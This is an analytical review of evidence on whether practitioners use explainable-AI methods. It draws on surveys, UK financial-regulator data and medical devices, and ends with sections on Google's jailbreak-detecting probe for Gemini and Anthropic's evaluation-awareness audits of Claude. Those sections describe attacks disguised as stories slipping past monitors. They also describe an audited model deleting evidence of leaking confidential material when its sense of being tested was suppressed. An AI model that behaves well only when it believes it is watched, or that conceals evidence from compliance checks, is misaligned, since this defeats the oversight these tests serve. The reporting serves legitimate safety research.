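The 24 mentions of feature attribution were spread over 16 techniques. Some variety makes sense because tasks differ, but eight respondents said they hadn't known which method to choose. To check whether explanations were correct, 15 people compared them with expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative metric and four ran a user study. Five didn't check but assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations, and three didn't check and weren't sure whether they were right.

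Only one respondent said the method hadn't helped at all, which fits poorly with what Moshkovitz and colleagues claim, that explanations are often generated and then discarded. They point out that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and Kaur and colleagues had already shown that people can trust a tool they misread. These are good reasons to doubt the 76.5%, but the answers still aren't evidence that explanations go unused.

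Moshkovitz and colleagues also overstate some of their results. The questionnaire let respondents say they had "encountered challenges" integrating a method, but the researchers later write that 38.2% "could not integrate" explanations into their workflows. They also write that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that they matter for real work. But about a third of the respondents did use a metric, and none of the published questions asked the others why they didn't.

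All nine people who had used only interpretable models found them at least moderately helpful, and seven said the models helped significantly. This gives some support to Rudin's position, but nine people are too few to show that interpretable models serve their users better. Three of the nine also said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

### Fourteen practitioners, mostly in Germany

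*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024), a study from Stuttgart, has a sample closer to industry, with interviews of 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and LinkedIn, then asked them to suggest others. Interviewees needed at least two years of experience on AI projects, but didn't need to have used an explanation method.

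Habiba and colleagues describe SHAP and LIME as frequently used, but their detailed results link SHAP to five of the 14 interviewees and LIME to one. Two of the eight people listed as having "no standard practices" used SHAP, so the phrase doesn't mean that they used no tools. It seems to mean that they decided case by case. The interviewees used SHAP and LIME mainly with technical colleagues, and relied on plots, dashboards, plain-language summaries and meetings for everyone else.

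Ten of the 14 had difficulty communicating with people who lacked technical training. Seven mentioned the lack of a standard approach, and one of them said their team often had to write its own tools because there were no ready-made ones. Six said that complex models were hard to understand.

Nine interviewees saw a conflict between explanation and security or privacy. One had worked on detecting fraudulent car insurance claims, where fraudsters could learn what to avoid from a full explanation of why a claim looks suspicious. Withholding an explanation may be sensible in such a case.

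Seven interviewees said that explainability reduces accuracy. Rudin disputes this for many tabular datasets, and interviews can't settle the matter because they record what people believe. The objection also doesn't apply to every method. Replacing a neural network with a short scorecard may reduce accuracy, but running SHAP on a finished model doesn't change its predictions.

### Teams that work on language models

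There is less interview evidence about language models, and some of it concerns related subjects. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who work with text data for training or testing language models, in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*. All ten mentioned using spreadsheets, where they typically read a handful of examples and relied on their own judgement. Seven mentioned notebooks, which are documents for writing and running their own code.

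Only two of the ten interviewees mentioned tools with a graphical interface for exploring data or interpreting models. Neither was among the four who build tools for a living. The study puts both purposes in one category, so it's possible that neither person used an interpretability tool. Others may have used such tools without mentioning them in a 30-minute interview.

Qian and colleagues report that people knew about the existing tools and had tried them, so lack of awareness doesn't explain the result. Google's own researchers develop several of these tools. The toolmakers thought the field was changing too fast for anyone to know yet what people needed. People who worked on models and evaluation thought their tasks were too specific for a general tool. One said each tool showed only one aspect of the data.

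However, participants' requirements were similar. Six wanted a summary of a dataset's main features that would also lead them to the relevant examples, four wanted checks for toxic or unsafe text, and three wanted to see how text lengths were distributed. Participants also had to share data with directors and lawyers, who can all open a spreadsheet. A tool with better analysis can't easily replace spreadsheets, because it is much less useful if only one member of the group adopts it.

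These interviews are indirect evidence about explainable AI, because looking through training data is not the same as explaining a model. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) is also indirect evidence. It reports interviews with 12 people who evaluate systems built on language models, such as chatbots and search engines. The interviewers asked about problems with published tests for harms such as stereotyping, including whether the results were interpretable. In that study, "interpretable" means that people involved with the system can understand a test's results, not that they can understand how the model works internally.

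*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) draws on interviews about explanation methods with practitioners in industry and academia. The interviewees work on systems that process text, which include older uses such as sentiment analysis as well as large language models. They disagreed on what explainability means, and one of their main difficulties was judging whether an explanation was good.

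### Obstacles that recur

Several obstacles came up in more than one study, even though the researchers asked different people in different ways.

| Obstacle | Where it came up |
|---|---|
| Explaining results to people without technical training | Hong and colleagues; Habiba and colleagues (10 of 14); Moshkovitz and colleagues (15 of 34) |
| Judging whether an explanation is right | Bhatt and colleagues; Moshkovitz and colleagues (15 of 34); *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* |
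| Fitting tools into existing systems | Hong and colleagues; Moshkovitz and colleagues (13 of 34); Qian and colleagues, for data tools |
| Computing cost or volume of data | Bhatt and colleagues; Hong and colleagues; Habiba and colleagues (3 of 14); Moshkovitz and colleagues (10 of 34) |
| No agreed purpose, definition or standard method | Bhatt and colleagues; Habiba and colleagues (7 of 14); *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* |
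| Security or privacy | Bhatt and colleagues (3 organisations); Habiba and colleagues (9 of 14) |

The obstacles in the table are probably real for many users, because separate groups of people are unlikely to have all invented them. The counts don't show which obstacle matters most, because someone may mention a problem that took up an afternoon and forget one that stopped the project.

Other obstacles each appear in only one of these studies. One organisation had the trouble with outliers in influence functions, and another couldn't combine its heat maps. Only Hong and colleagues stress the shortage of tools for comparing models. Such problems may still be common, because the other researchers may not have asked about them. For example, the published answers to the 2026 questionnaire include no option on privacy, so the lack of privacy complaints there is only weak evidence that privacy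 isn't an obstacle.

The studies disagree more about regulation. The people Hong and colleagues interviewed often gave compliance as a reason for wanting explanations, and four of the 14 in the Stuttgart study described explainability as a legal or regulatory requirement. In the questionnaire, only three of 34 gave compliance as a goal, probably because most respondents were academics, whose projects seldom have to satisfy a regulator.

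### Why these samples can't show how many people use the tools

Interviews with only companies that use explanation methods can't show how common those methods are. Suppose a researcher looks for 20 such companies to interview among 1,000 that use machine learning. The researcher would find 20 whether 100 of the companies (10%) or 900 (90%) used explanation methods, and every company in the sample would use them in either case.

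Bhatt and colleagues spoke to about 30 people about deployment and about 20 whose teams had no explanation tools. Although the study included people without the tools, these proportions can't be used to estimate how many practitioners use explanations, because they reflect how the researchers set up the study.

Selection can also distort survey results about how helpful the tools are. Suppose 100 people try a method, 60 give up on it, and 31 of the remaining 40 find it helpful. In a survey of current users, 78% would say it is helpful, but the share among everyone who tried it could be as low as 31%. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about a recent project, so people who had since given up could still have answered, but they had less reason to fill in a questionnaire about explanation methods. Anyone with several projects could also choose the one that went best.

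The Stuttgart and Google studies chose people for their work, not for their use of explanation methods, so the results are somewhat more informative about how common the tools are. Only a minority in each study mentioned specialised tools. Five of 14 people mentioned SHAP in one, and two of ten mentioned graphical tools in the other. These figures are not reliable rates of use, because the samples were tiny and came from the researchers' own networks or employer, and the figures count only what came up in conversation. A reliable rate would require asking a direct question of a sample chosen without regard to use. Regulators come closer to this when they survey the firms they supervise.

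### Reasons that a count would miss

Interviewers can reply that they did not set out to measure how often methods are used, and that such a rate is easy to misread on its own. A count of deployed methods at the organisations Bhatt and colleagues studied would show influence functions at only one, and a reader might conclude that nobody wanted them. In the interviews, more than half of the organisations preferred influence functions for their purpose, and the one insurance project that tried them had trouble with slow computation and outliers. A faster method that handles outliers better might therefore find users, which the count alone would not suggest.

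A count would also not distinguish a bank that computes SHAP values to find errors from one that computes them to satisfy its auditors, but an interviewer can ask each bank why it computes them.

The reasons people give may not be the real ones, though. At Google, several people said they relied on spreadsheets because their needs were unusual, then described much the same needs as their colleagues. One toolmaker said "there's no tooling so people don't use tooling so tooling doesn't develop". If that is right, individual users' reasons don't fully explain why the tools are rarely used, because each person is reacting to what everyone else does.

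People who don't use the tools are best placed to explain low uptake, but researchers have asked them little about it. Data scientists without explanation tools told Bhatt and colleagues that they wanted to debug poor predictions, notice when incoming data had changed, prepare for audits and answer customers' complaints. Explanation methods already existed for at least some of these tasks. The published questions for these data scientists covered what gave them trouble and whether explanations would help, but not why their teams had never adopted a tool.

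## What financial firms, software and medical devices show about use

Two UK regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), surveyed financial firms in 2024, and 81% of the firms that used AI said they also used some method of explaining it (*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2024). This is the strongest evidence against the claim that practitioners don't use explainable AI, because the regulators surveyed an industry rather than seeking out people interested in explanations.

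### How many firms the 81% covers

Of the survey's 118 respondents, 75%, or about 88 firms, were already using AI. Applying the 81% to those firms gives about 72, or 61% of all respondents.

The most popular methods were feature importance, at 72%, and Shapley values, at 64%. Feature importance ranks a model's inputs by their overall influence. The report doesn't give the base for these percentages, but it can't be all 118 respondents, because 72% of 118 is about 85 firms and only 72 used any method.

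| If the percentages are shares of | Firms in the base | Feature importance | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| firms using AI | about 88 | about 64 | about 57 |
| firms using an explainability method | about 72 | about 52 | about 46 |

On either reading, between 39% and 48% of all respondents used Shapley values, so SHAP is in common use in this industry. More than half of firms used three or more methods, which fits what data scientists told Krishna and colleagues about running several methods on the same prediction.

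These figures count firms, and a firm counts as a user even if it explains only one model. The median firm using AI had nine use cases, and the medians for the largest UK and international banks were 39 and 49. Suppose ten firms have nine use cases each, and only eight of the firms explain any, with one explained use case each. Then 80% of the firms use an explanation method, but only 8 of the 90 use cases (9%) have an explanation. The actual share of use cases with an explanation could be far higher, but the published results don't include it.

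Counting firms also helps to reconcile the survey with the interviews in Stuttgart, where only five of 14 practitioners mentioned SHAP. Suppose a bank employs 20 data scientists and each has a 10% chance of using SHAP, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them uses it is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

So a tool that one data scientist in ten uses could still turn up in 88% of such banks. That figure assumes that data scientists choose their tools independently, when in fact colleagues copy each other. Even so, a survey of firms will nearly always produce a higher figure than a survey of the people who work in them.

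The mix of respondents may also have raised the figure. The Bank of England and FCA's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), the previous survey in the series, went to 168 firms and got 71 responses. The Bank heard from 70% of the firms it approached, and the FCA from 21%. According to the report, firms already using machine learning may have been more likely to respond, no small fintech firms or start-ups responded, and the results don't represent the whole industry. Similar caution seems sensible for the 2024 survey, in which UK banks, international banks and insurers made up 87 of the 118 respondents.

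Firms were also answering their own regulators. The published results are anonymous, but the 2024 report thanks the surveyed firms' supervisors for their help, so respondents may have expected their supervisors to see the answers. A bank that admits to its supervisor that it cannot explain its models can expect further questions, so firms have a reason to count anything that could pass as an explainability method, such as a ranking of inputs that the modelling software produced by default.

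The survey is therefore good evidence of uptake at the lowest of the four levels, but not at the other three.

### Why finance may differ from other industries

Financial firms often use the kind of model that SHAP handles best. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all use cases in 2024, and transformers, the design behind most language models, were second at 10%. A gradient boosting model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it. A person can read one of these trees but not several hundred at once, so the model's predictions need explaining.

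The inputs are usually columns in a table, such as income, debt or the number of missed payments. An analyst can understand "income: +15" without knowing anything about the model's decision trees. SHAP also runs quickly on tree-based models. The company that wanted to combine heat maps from 100 million video frames had neither advantage.

This fit between model and method already existed in 2022, when the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms for details of their most advanced machine-learning application and of one in a critical business area. Firms used tree-based models in 57% of these cases, and almost all the applications relied on structured data.

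Banks also have to validate their models. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has published a statement on how it expects banks to manage model risk, and US regulators have similar guidance. In practice, a model's developers usually have to satisfy colleagues who did not build it, and an explanation gives those colleagues something to examine. The risk analysts in the study by Bhatt and colleagues used Shapley values for this purpose.

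Validation therefore makes second-level use likely in many banks, since the people who check a model have to look at something. It could also lead to third-level changes if a validator sees that a model relies heavily on an input it shouldn't use and sends the model back. The surveys don't measure either of these effects.

Neither survey asked firms why they chose their methods, so we don't know which of the two reasons matters more. Retailers that predict which customers will leave may also use gradient boosting on tables of named columns, but no banking supervisor expects them to validate their models. If retailers use SHAP about as much as banks do, the type of model probably matters more than the rules. If they use it much less, the 81% figure is a poor guide to other industries.

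The 2022 report also lists explanation tools as just one of six ways firms validated their models. The most common was monitoring a model's outcomes against a benchmark, such as past profitability or customer satisfaction, and the second most common was checking data quality. In 63% of cases, firms compared the results with those of a model that didn't use machine learning.

It is hard to say whether use of explanation tools rose between 2022 and 2024 because the categories changed. In 2022, "explainability tools" meant tools that explain a model's inner workings and go beyond testing its inputs and outputs. A separate category, black-box testing, covered feeding a model different inputs to understand how it makes predictions. LIME and the versions of SHAP that work on any model do this. A bank that used LIME could have put it in either category in 2022, but in 2024 LIME would have counted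 as an explainability method.

### Methods in use and models understood

Many firms that use explanation tools don't claim to understand their AI fully. In 2024, 34% of the firms using or planning to use AI said they completely understood the technologies they used, and 46% said they partly understood them. That 34% is about 34 firms, while about 72 firms used an explainability method, so at least 38 of those 72 did not claim complete understanding.

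The Bank of England and FCA attribute the partial understanding largely to third-party models, which made up a third of all use cases. A bank can often compute SHAP values for a vendor's credit score if the vendor lets it run the model on many altered applications. But the values may not help much if one of the most important inputs is a score that the vendor calculates and won't describe.

Explainability also remained an obstacle to using AI. "Appropriate transparency and explainability" was a large constraint for 16% of firms, a medium one for 38% and a small one for 25%. This doesn't show that the tools fail, because a bank may be satisfied with SHAP on its existing credit models and still hold back a language model that it has no comparable way to explain.

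IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 63% of 300 banking leaders surveyed in 31 countries said they would use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. The question was hypothetical, and one of the survey's backers, SAS, sells software for managing risk. These banks could still use SHAP heavily, because a bank can choose a black box and then run a post-hoc method on it. Rudin objects to this practice, but it would count as uptake in a survey of tool use.

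There is much less evidence about customers. The most common uses of AI in 2024 were internal processes (41% of respondents), cybersecurity (37%) and fraud detection (33%). People don't generally expect a bank to explain its network alarms or fraud alerts to account holders, so all 72 firms could have answered truthfully without giving any customer an explanation.

The FCA has since looked at what customers receive, and in October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision of firms, its contacts with the industry and its own testing programmes. According to *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain a complex system in technical detail. It wants consumers to know when a firm is using AI, the AI's role and limits, and what they can do if something goes wrong.

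One of its concerns is firms that give consumers technical explanations they can't understand. This suggests that some explanations reach the people affected (the fourth level) but don't help them. In the FCA's own experiment on credit refusals, people who saw the exact rule behind a decision became worse at spotting a bad one. None of this shows what share of customers receive an explanation, or what share get a useful one.

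### The shift to generative AI

The Bank of England and FCA published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The AI that firms reported had changed a great deal in two years. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, now made up 56% of reported systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

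| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 71 | 118 | 196, of which 105 to the full survey |
| Respondents using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Foundation models or generative AI | not measured | 17% of use cases | 56% of systems |
| Third-party share | 17% | 33% | 39% |

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), another law firm's account, cautions against comparing 2026 directly with 2024, because both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. The survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* notes, so the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. In the third row, the 17% is the share of use cases that involve foundation models, large models that firms can adapt to many tasks, while the 56% is the share of systems that involve generative AI. Even so, a difference this large is unlikely to come from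 changes in wording alone.

The law firms' accounts don't give a 2026 figure for the share of firms using an explainability method. They do report that 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts for their most important third-party systems. This is not an update of the 2024 figure, because it measures reliance on suppliers' assurances rather than use of explainability methods.

As banks add generative AI, the share of their systems with SHAP values can fall even if they use SHAP as much as before. Suppose a bank had ten credit and fraud models, all with SHAP values, and then added 13 generative systems for drafting emails and summarising documents. Generative AI would make up 13 of its 23 systems, or 57%, and the share with SHAP values would fall from 100% to 43%. The bank would still be explaining the same ten models, and it would count as a user of explanation methods in a survey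 in both years.

The ten respondents with the most systems also accounted for 43% of all reported systems, so the 56% may mostly reflect what a few very large firms have bought or built. The 81% from 2024, by contrast, gave a large bank and a small lender equal weight.

SHAP is harder to apply to these newer systems. Shapley values divide a number, such as a credit score, but a chatbot's output is a passage of text. An analyst can calculate how much each word of the prompt raised the probability of a particular word in the reply, but that seldom answers the questions a bank would ask, such as why the chatbot told a customer that a fee didn't apply.

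Explanation is even harder when firms buy their systems from other companies. Third-party systems made up 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, meaning most important to the business or its customers. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party ones. Firms are instead negotiating contracts that require vendors to disclose information about training data, model behaviour and limitations. A bank with such a contract might understand its system better without running any explanation software, and a count of tools would not capture this.

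### From inner workings to outcomes

Some firms now question whether they should have to explain complex models. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, one for UK-focused and challenger banks, one for the largest international banks and one for insurers. Several participants said their usual way of validating models would not be sustainable as generative AI spread. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), the traditional emphasis on how inputs map to outputs "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex models. Several participants wanted risk managers to focus more on testing and monitoring outcomes and on setting limits for the whole system.

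Explaining a credit model's inner workings might mean checking that higher debt lowers the score for the right applicants. Testing its outcomes would mean checking whether the borrowers it approved repaid their loans, and whether its errors fell more heavily on some groups than others. A bank can also test a chatbot's outcomes by comparing a sample of its answers with the correct ones, without knowing how the chatbot produced them.

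The roundtables are evidence of what some participants think, not of what their firms do. Participants also had an interest in the outcome, because explaining a complex model costs money and they were speaking to the body that sets the expectations. But their view is close to the FCA's. One practice that concerned the FCA in October 2026 was a firm focusing only on how its model works instead of demonstrating good outcomes for customers.

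Outcome testing was already the most common way to validate machine learning in 2022, before generative AI had spread through the industry, so it is not a new idea that is only now replacing explanation. The roundtable participants seem to want a change of emphasis in how firms justify their models, which supervisors would have to accept.

Explainability is still on the regulators' agenda. The AI Consortium, a group through which the Bank and the FCA discuss AI with the industry, has a workshop on explainability and transparency in generative AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) also describe another workshop, on cases where firms can see little of a rented model's design, changes in performance or update schedule. Members noted that vendors often introduce changes at short notice. After such a change, an earlier explanation may no longer describe the model a firm is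 using.

The same problem affects outcome tests, unless firms repeat them. In the 2026 UK survey, monitoring and periodic review after release were significantly less common than checks before release. IT-Online reports that only 19% of the 300 banking leaders in the international survey had real-time monitoring for drift, the gradual change in a model's behaviour or accuracy as conditions change. Some firms may therefore be giving up on explaining their newest systems before they have the monitoring meant to replace those explanations.

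Outcome tests also may not show why a model fails. If a lender finds that its model wrongly refuses twice as many self-employed applicants as employees, the cause could be a faulty income field, too few self-employed people in the training data or something else. SHAP values for the wrongly refused applicants would be a sensible place to start. A bank that validates its models mainly by their outcomes could still use explanations for debugging, at the third level, while computing far fewer of them.

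In 2022, UK firms ranked explainability and interpretability as the highest risk that machine learning posed to them. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a global survey, also lists lack of explainability among the top-ranked risks. This concern is a reason to expect some use of tools such as SHAP, but the rankings don't measure how many firms use them.

### Downloads and public code

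Software records cover every industry and don't depend on what people choose to tell a regulator. SHAP, LIME and Captum (a library for explaining PyTorch neural networks) are free Python packages, which programmers usually install from a public index that logs each download. However, a download doesn't mean that anyone read an explanation.

Automated installs are one reason download counts overstate use. Many software teams test each code change on a fresh virtual machine, which has to install every package again. If a team makes 20 changes a day on 250 working days, a project that uses SHAP can generate 5,000 downloads in a year, even if the team looked at its SHAP charts only once or never.

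Another cause is dependencies, the packages that a program needs to run. If a popular toolkit for building models lists SHAP as a dependency, everyone who installs the toolkit also downloads SHAP, including people who have never heard of it. A jump in downloads may then mean only that the toolkit's developers added SHAP as a dependency.

Download counts can also miss real use. A bank may copy approved packages to its own server for security reasons, so 200 employees could install SHAP while the public log shows one download. Others may not need the package, because XGBoost, a gradient boosting library mentioned in the 2022 survey, can calculate SHAP values itself. Downloads probably overstate how many people use explanation tools overall, but for banks the count could be too high or too low.

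Comparing SHAP's downloads with those of a general machine-learning library removes some of the error in download counts. If automated testing doubles the downloads of every Python package, the ratio between the two stays the same. A rising ratio is therefore better evidence of growing interest than a rising total. Dependencies can still distort the ratio, because other software may automatically install one package but not the other.

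Public code gives somewhat stronger evidence. If a program loads SHAP and draws a chart, someone probably meant to run it, which is uptake at the first level. But public repositories are full of coursework, tutorials and research projects, so a researcher looking for practitioners would have to separate these from working products. The researcher would still see little from finance or medicine, because code such as a bank's fraud model stays private.

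A repository's change history can occasionally reveal more. For example, a developer might remove an input from a model and write in the accompanying note that SHAP had shown the input was leaking the answer. The history would then document a case of the third level, including the explanation, the decision and the date. Developers rarely have a reason to write such detailed notes, so a search for them would find only some of the cases.

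### Explanations in medical devices

Authorised medical devices are closer to real use than most models in research papers on cancer imaging. Manufacturers must usually satisfy a regulator before selling diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, with summaries of many of them. In principle, a researcher could read these documents and count the devices that give users an explanation.

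The researcher would first have to decide what an explanation is. When software built to find tumours draws a box around a suspected one on a scan, the box is its answer. If the software instead estimates a patient's risk of cancer and highlights the tissue that raised the estimate, the highlighting is an explanation. The two images may look almost identical on a radiologist's screen, so whether most detection software counts as explainable would depend on how strictly the researcher defines an explanation.

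Even a careful count would measure only what manufacturers offer. A device that computes a heat map for every scan satisfies the first level as soon as a hospital switches it on. A researcher would need the hospital's records, or would have to watch radiologists at work, to learn whether anyone opens the map or changes a diagnosis because of it. Giving the patient an explanation is a further step, which many devices leave to the doctor.

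A low count would also be weak evidence of what clinicians want. A data scientist at a bank can install SHAP in a few minutes and run it on the bank's own model, but a radiologist usually can't add an explanation method to an authorised product. The manufacturer controls the software and may need the regulator's approval for a significant change. If a device shows only a score, the radiologist has to work without an explanation, even if one would have been useful.

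## How AI developers use interpretability on their own models

A company that trains its own language model has the model's weights and can change the software around the model, whereas the radiologist depends on a manufacturer. The large developers also employ interpretability researchers. If tools for examining a model's internals are useful anywhere, they should be useful at these companies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, have both published detailed accounts of how they use these tools.

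A method that works in a paper may never be used outside the research team. If staff use it in an audit before a model's release, somebody has at least examined the output, although the company might have made the same decision without it. A method that runs in a product affects users, and the company pays to run it every day. Google has deployed a probe in a product.

### How a probe became part of Gemini

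Some people ask language models for help with breaking into computer systems. Developers train models to refuse, but attackers get around the training with jailbreaks, prompts written to bypass it. A developer can have a second language model screen every request, but if that model is as capable as the first, it may double the cost of the service. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a cheaper option on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes its activations anyway in order to answer, so a probe adds only a small calculation. They built theirs in five steps:

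1. They collected labelled examples. Security experts chose and labelled short attack requests, along with harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Ordinary traffic with personal details removed supplied more harmless examples.
2. They ran each example through the model and recorded the activations at one layer near the middle. This gives one vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word.
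3. They trained a classifier to give attacks high scores and harmless requests low ones. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate examples.
4. They set a threshold, the score above which the system treats a request as an attack.
5. They tested the probe on inputs unlike its training data, including far longer prompts, conversations that turn malicious only after several messages, and jailbreaks.

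To set the threshold, they minimised a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on different sets of examples:

$$\text{error}=\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ was 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. A false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

Attacks are rare, so most of the requests that a probe flags can be harmless. Suppose that 100 of a million short coding requests are attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of harmless coding requests. At those rates, it would catch 91 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Only 1.3% of the flagged requests would be attacks, and a company that refused every flagged request would soon lose customers.

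One remedy is to use the probe alone only for clear cases. The system accepts requests with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores and sends the rest to a language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than with the probe or Flash alone. They also report that such a combination can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, the uncertainty is large, and the error ranges overlap at most settings.

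### Long prompts and disguised attacks

The simplest probes failed badly when an attack was buried in a long prompt, because they average their scores over all the tokens. If each of an attack's 200 tokens scores 10, and each of the 900,000 tokens of harmless code around it scores −1, the average is −0.998, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the attack but causes false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues average the scores within every stretch of ten tokens and then take the highest average.

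| How the monitor scores a long prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 88% | 0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, same learned probe | 0% | 44% |
| Highest average over ten tokens (selected) | 3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt | 6% | 0.7% |

The selected probe's training data contained no long prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

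On the weighted measure, the selected probe had an error of 2.64% across all the tests, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues write in one passage that a variant of the probe outperforms all the language models, but its error in their table is 2.50%, higher than that of either Gemini model. Their more modest claim of comparable performance at a fraction of the cost is better supported.

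The selected probe's overall error was low, but it missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as parts of a story. Using a language model instead wouldn't have solved the problem, since Flash missed 21% and Pro 34%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

They report that this work informed Google's successful deployment of probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, not live traffic, so the deployed probes may do better or worse.

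The probe doesn't fit neatly into the four levels of uptake. Google uses it in regular work, and its score can change what happens to a request, but nobody has to look at the score. Although the probe comes from interpretability research, Google doesn't use it to explain to users or its own staff why a request looked like an attack.

### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has also used model internals to check whether its safety tests can be trusted. Many of these tests are honeypots, invented situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. If a model behaves well only because the situation looks like a test, it may not behave well in real work. This problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness, sometimes shows in a model's written answer, but it could also affect behaviour without appearing there.

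Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model in 2025, describes how the company looked for evaluation awareness inside the model. Researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests of misbehaviour, some of the features that had grown most during training responded to fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text.

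They then suppressed such features to see what the model would do. They also made their own directions by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario." In total, they tested 14 directions, pushing the model's activations against each one at every token.

In one scenario, Claude played an assistant at a company where it had been sharing confidential techniques with students. A compliance scan was coming, and a maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the evidence unseen. Claude normally refused to delete it. When the researchers suppressed an internal direction representing the concept of being tested, Claude did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

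| Test | Misbehaviour, normal model | Misbehaviour with awareness suppressed | Older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypot prompts | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| 50 prompts inviting research sabotage | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | – |

To test whether any strong interference would make the model behave badly, the researchers pushed it along ten random feature directions. It never misbehaved on the honeypots, which is good evidence that the meaning of the directions mattered. How much it mattered is less clear, because the researchers tuned the strength by hand to get large effects, and the 9% is the worst of 14 results. They also admit that the interference may have damaged the model's reasoning somewhat.

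Anthropic is reassured that the new model still misbehaved no more often than Claude Sonnet 4. On the honeypots, the new model's worst case was only two or three prompts better, which could easily be chance. The sabotage test is much stronger evidence for the claim.

The researchers also checked whether the features mattered when nobody interfered with them. They used four of the features to try to predict misbehaviour in 1,000 responses from the early version. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the predictions were better than chance, but weak. So evaluation awareness explains a little of the model's good behaviour, but probably not most of it.

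The audit also included a method from Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, which exaggerates the changes between two models. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the method computes

$$\text{amplified}=\text{new}+\alpha\,(\text{new}-\text{old})$$

If a word scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, setting $\alpha=1$ raises its score to 4. The amplified Claude more often produced remarks that it was in a test. The method uses the model's output scores rather than its activations, so it is only loosely an example of reading internals. Still, a developer used a smaller company's research in a release audit.

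Orgad and colleagues list Anthropic's analysis of activations in a safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 among their examples of interpretability work that is both concrete and well validated. But by their definition, an insight counts as leading to action only if it changed a decision. In its conclusions from the audit, Anthropic calls for more realistic tests and recommends such audits as a standard part of safety checks before release. It doesn't name any change to the model's training or release. The audit clearly reached the second level of uptake, and it may have made staff more confident in releasing the model, but it isn't a documented case of the third level.

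### Later system cards

Anthropic followed its own recommendation in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which again has sections on suppressing evaluation awareness and on comparing the internals of different models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its finding that suppressing this awareness led to modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour.

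Anthropic introduced a 24-hour testing period for Claude Mythos Preview before its own staff could use the model as an agent, according to *Section 4a*, part of an unofficial summary of the model's card. Interpretability researchers took part, alongside alignment and security staff. The testing period changed how the company makes decisions, but that change is hard to attribute to interpretability in particular because there were about a dozen lines of testing. The testing missed the most concerning behaviour, which staff found later by monitoring the model in use.

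In the same summary, *White-Box Interpretability* reports that the sparse autoencoder for Mythos Preview produced features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Evaluation Awareness* reports internal signs of test awareness in about 29% of audit scenarios, and the summary treats behaviour in the other 71% as the more reliable evidence. This is a sensible practical use because it helps auditors identify which results to discount. When Anthropic suppressed the model's test awareness, the model cooperated more with misuse, though deception and power-seeking changed little.

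By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

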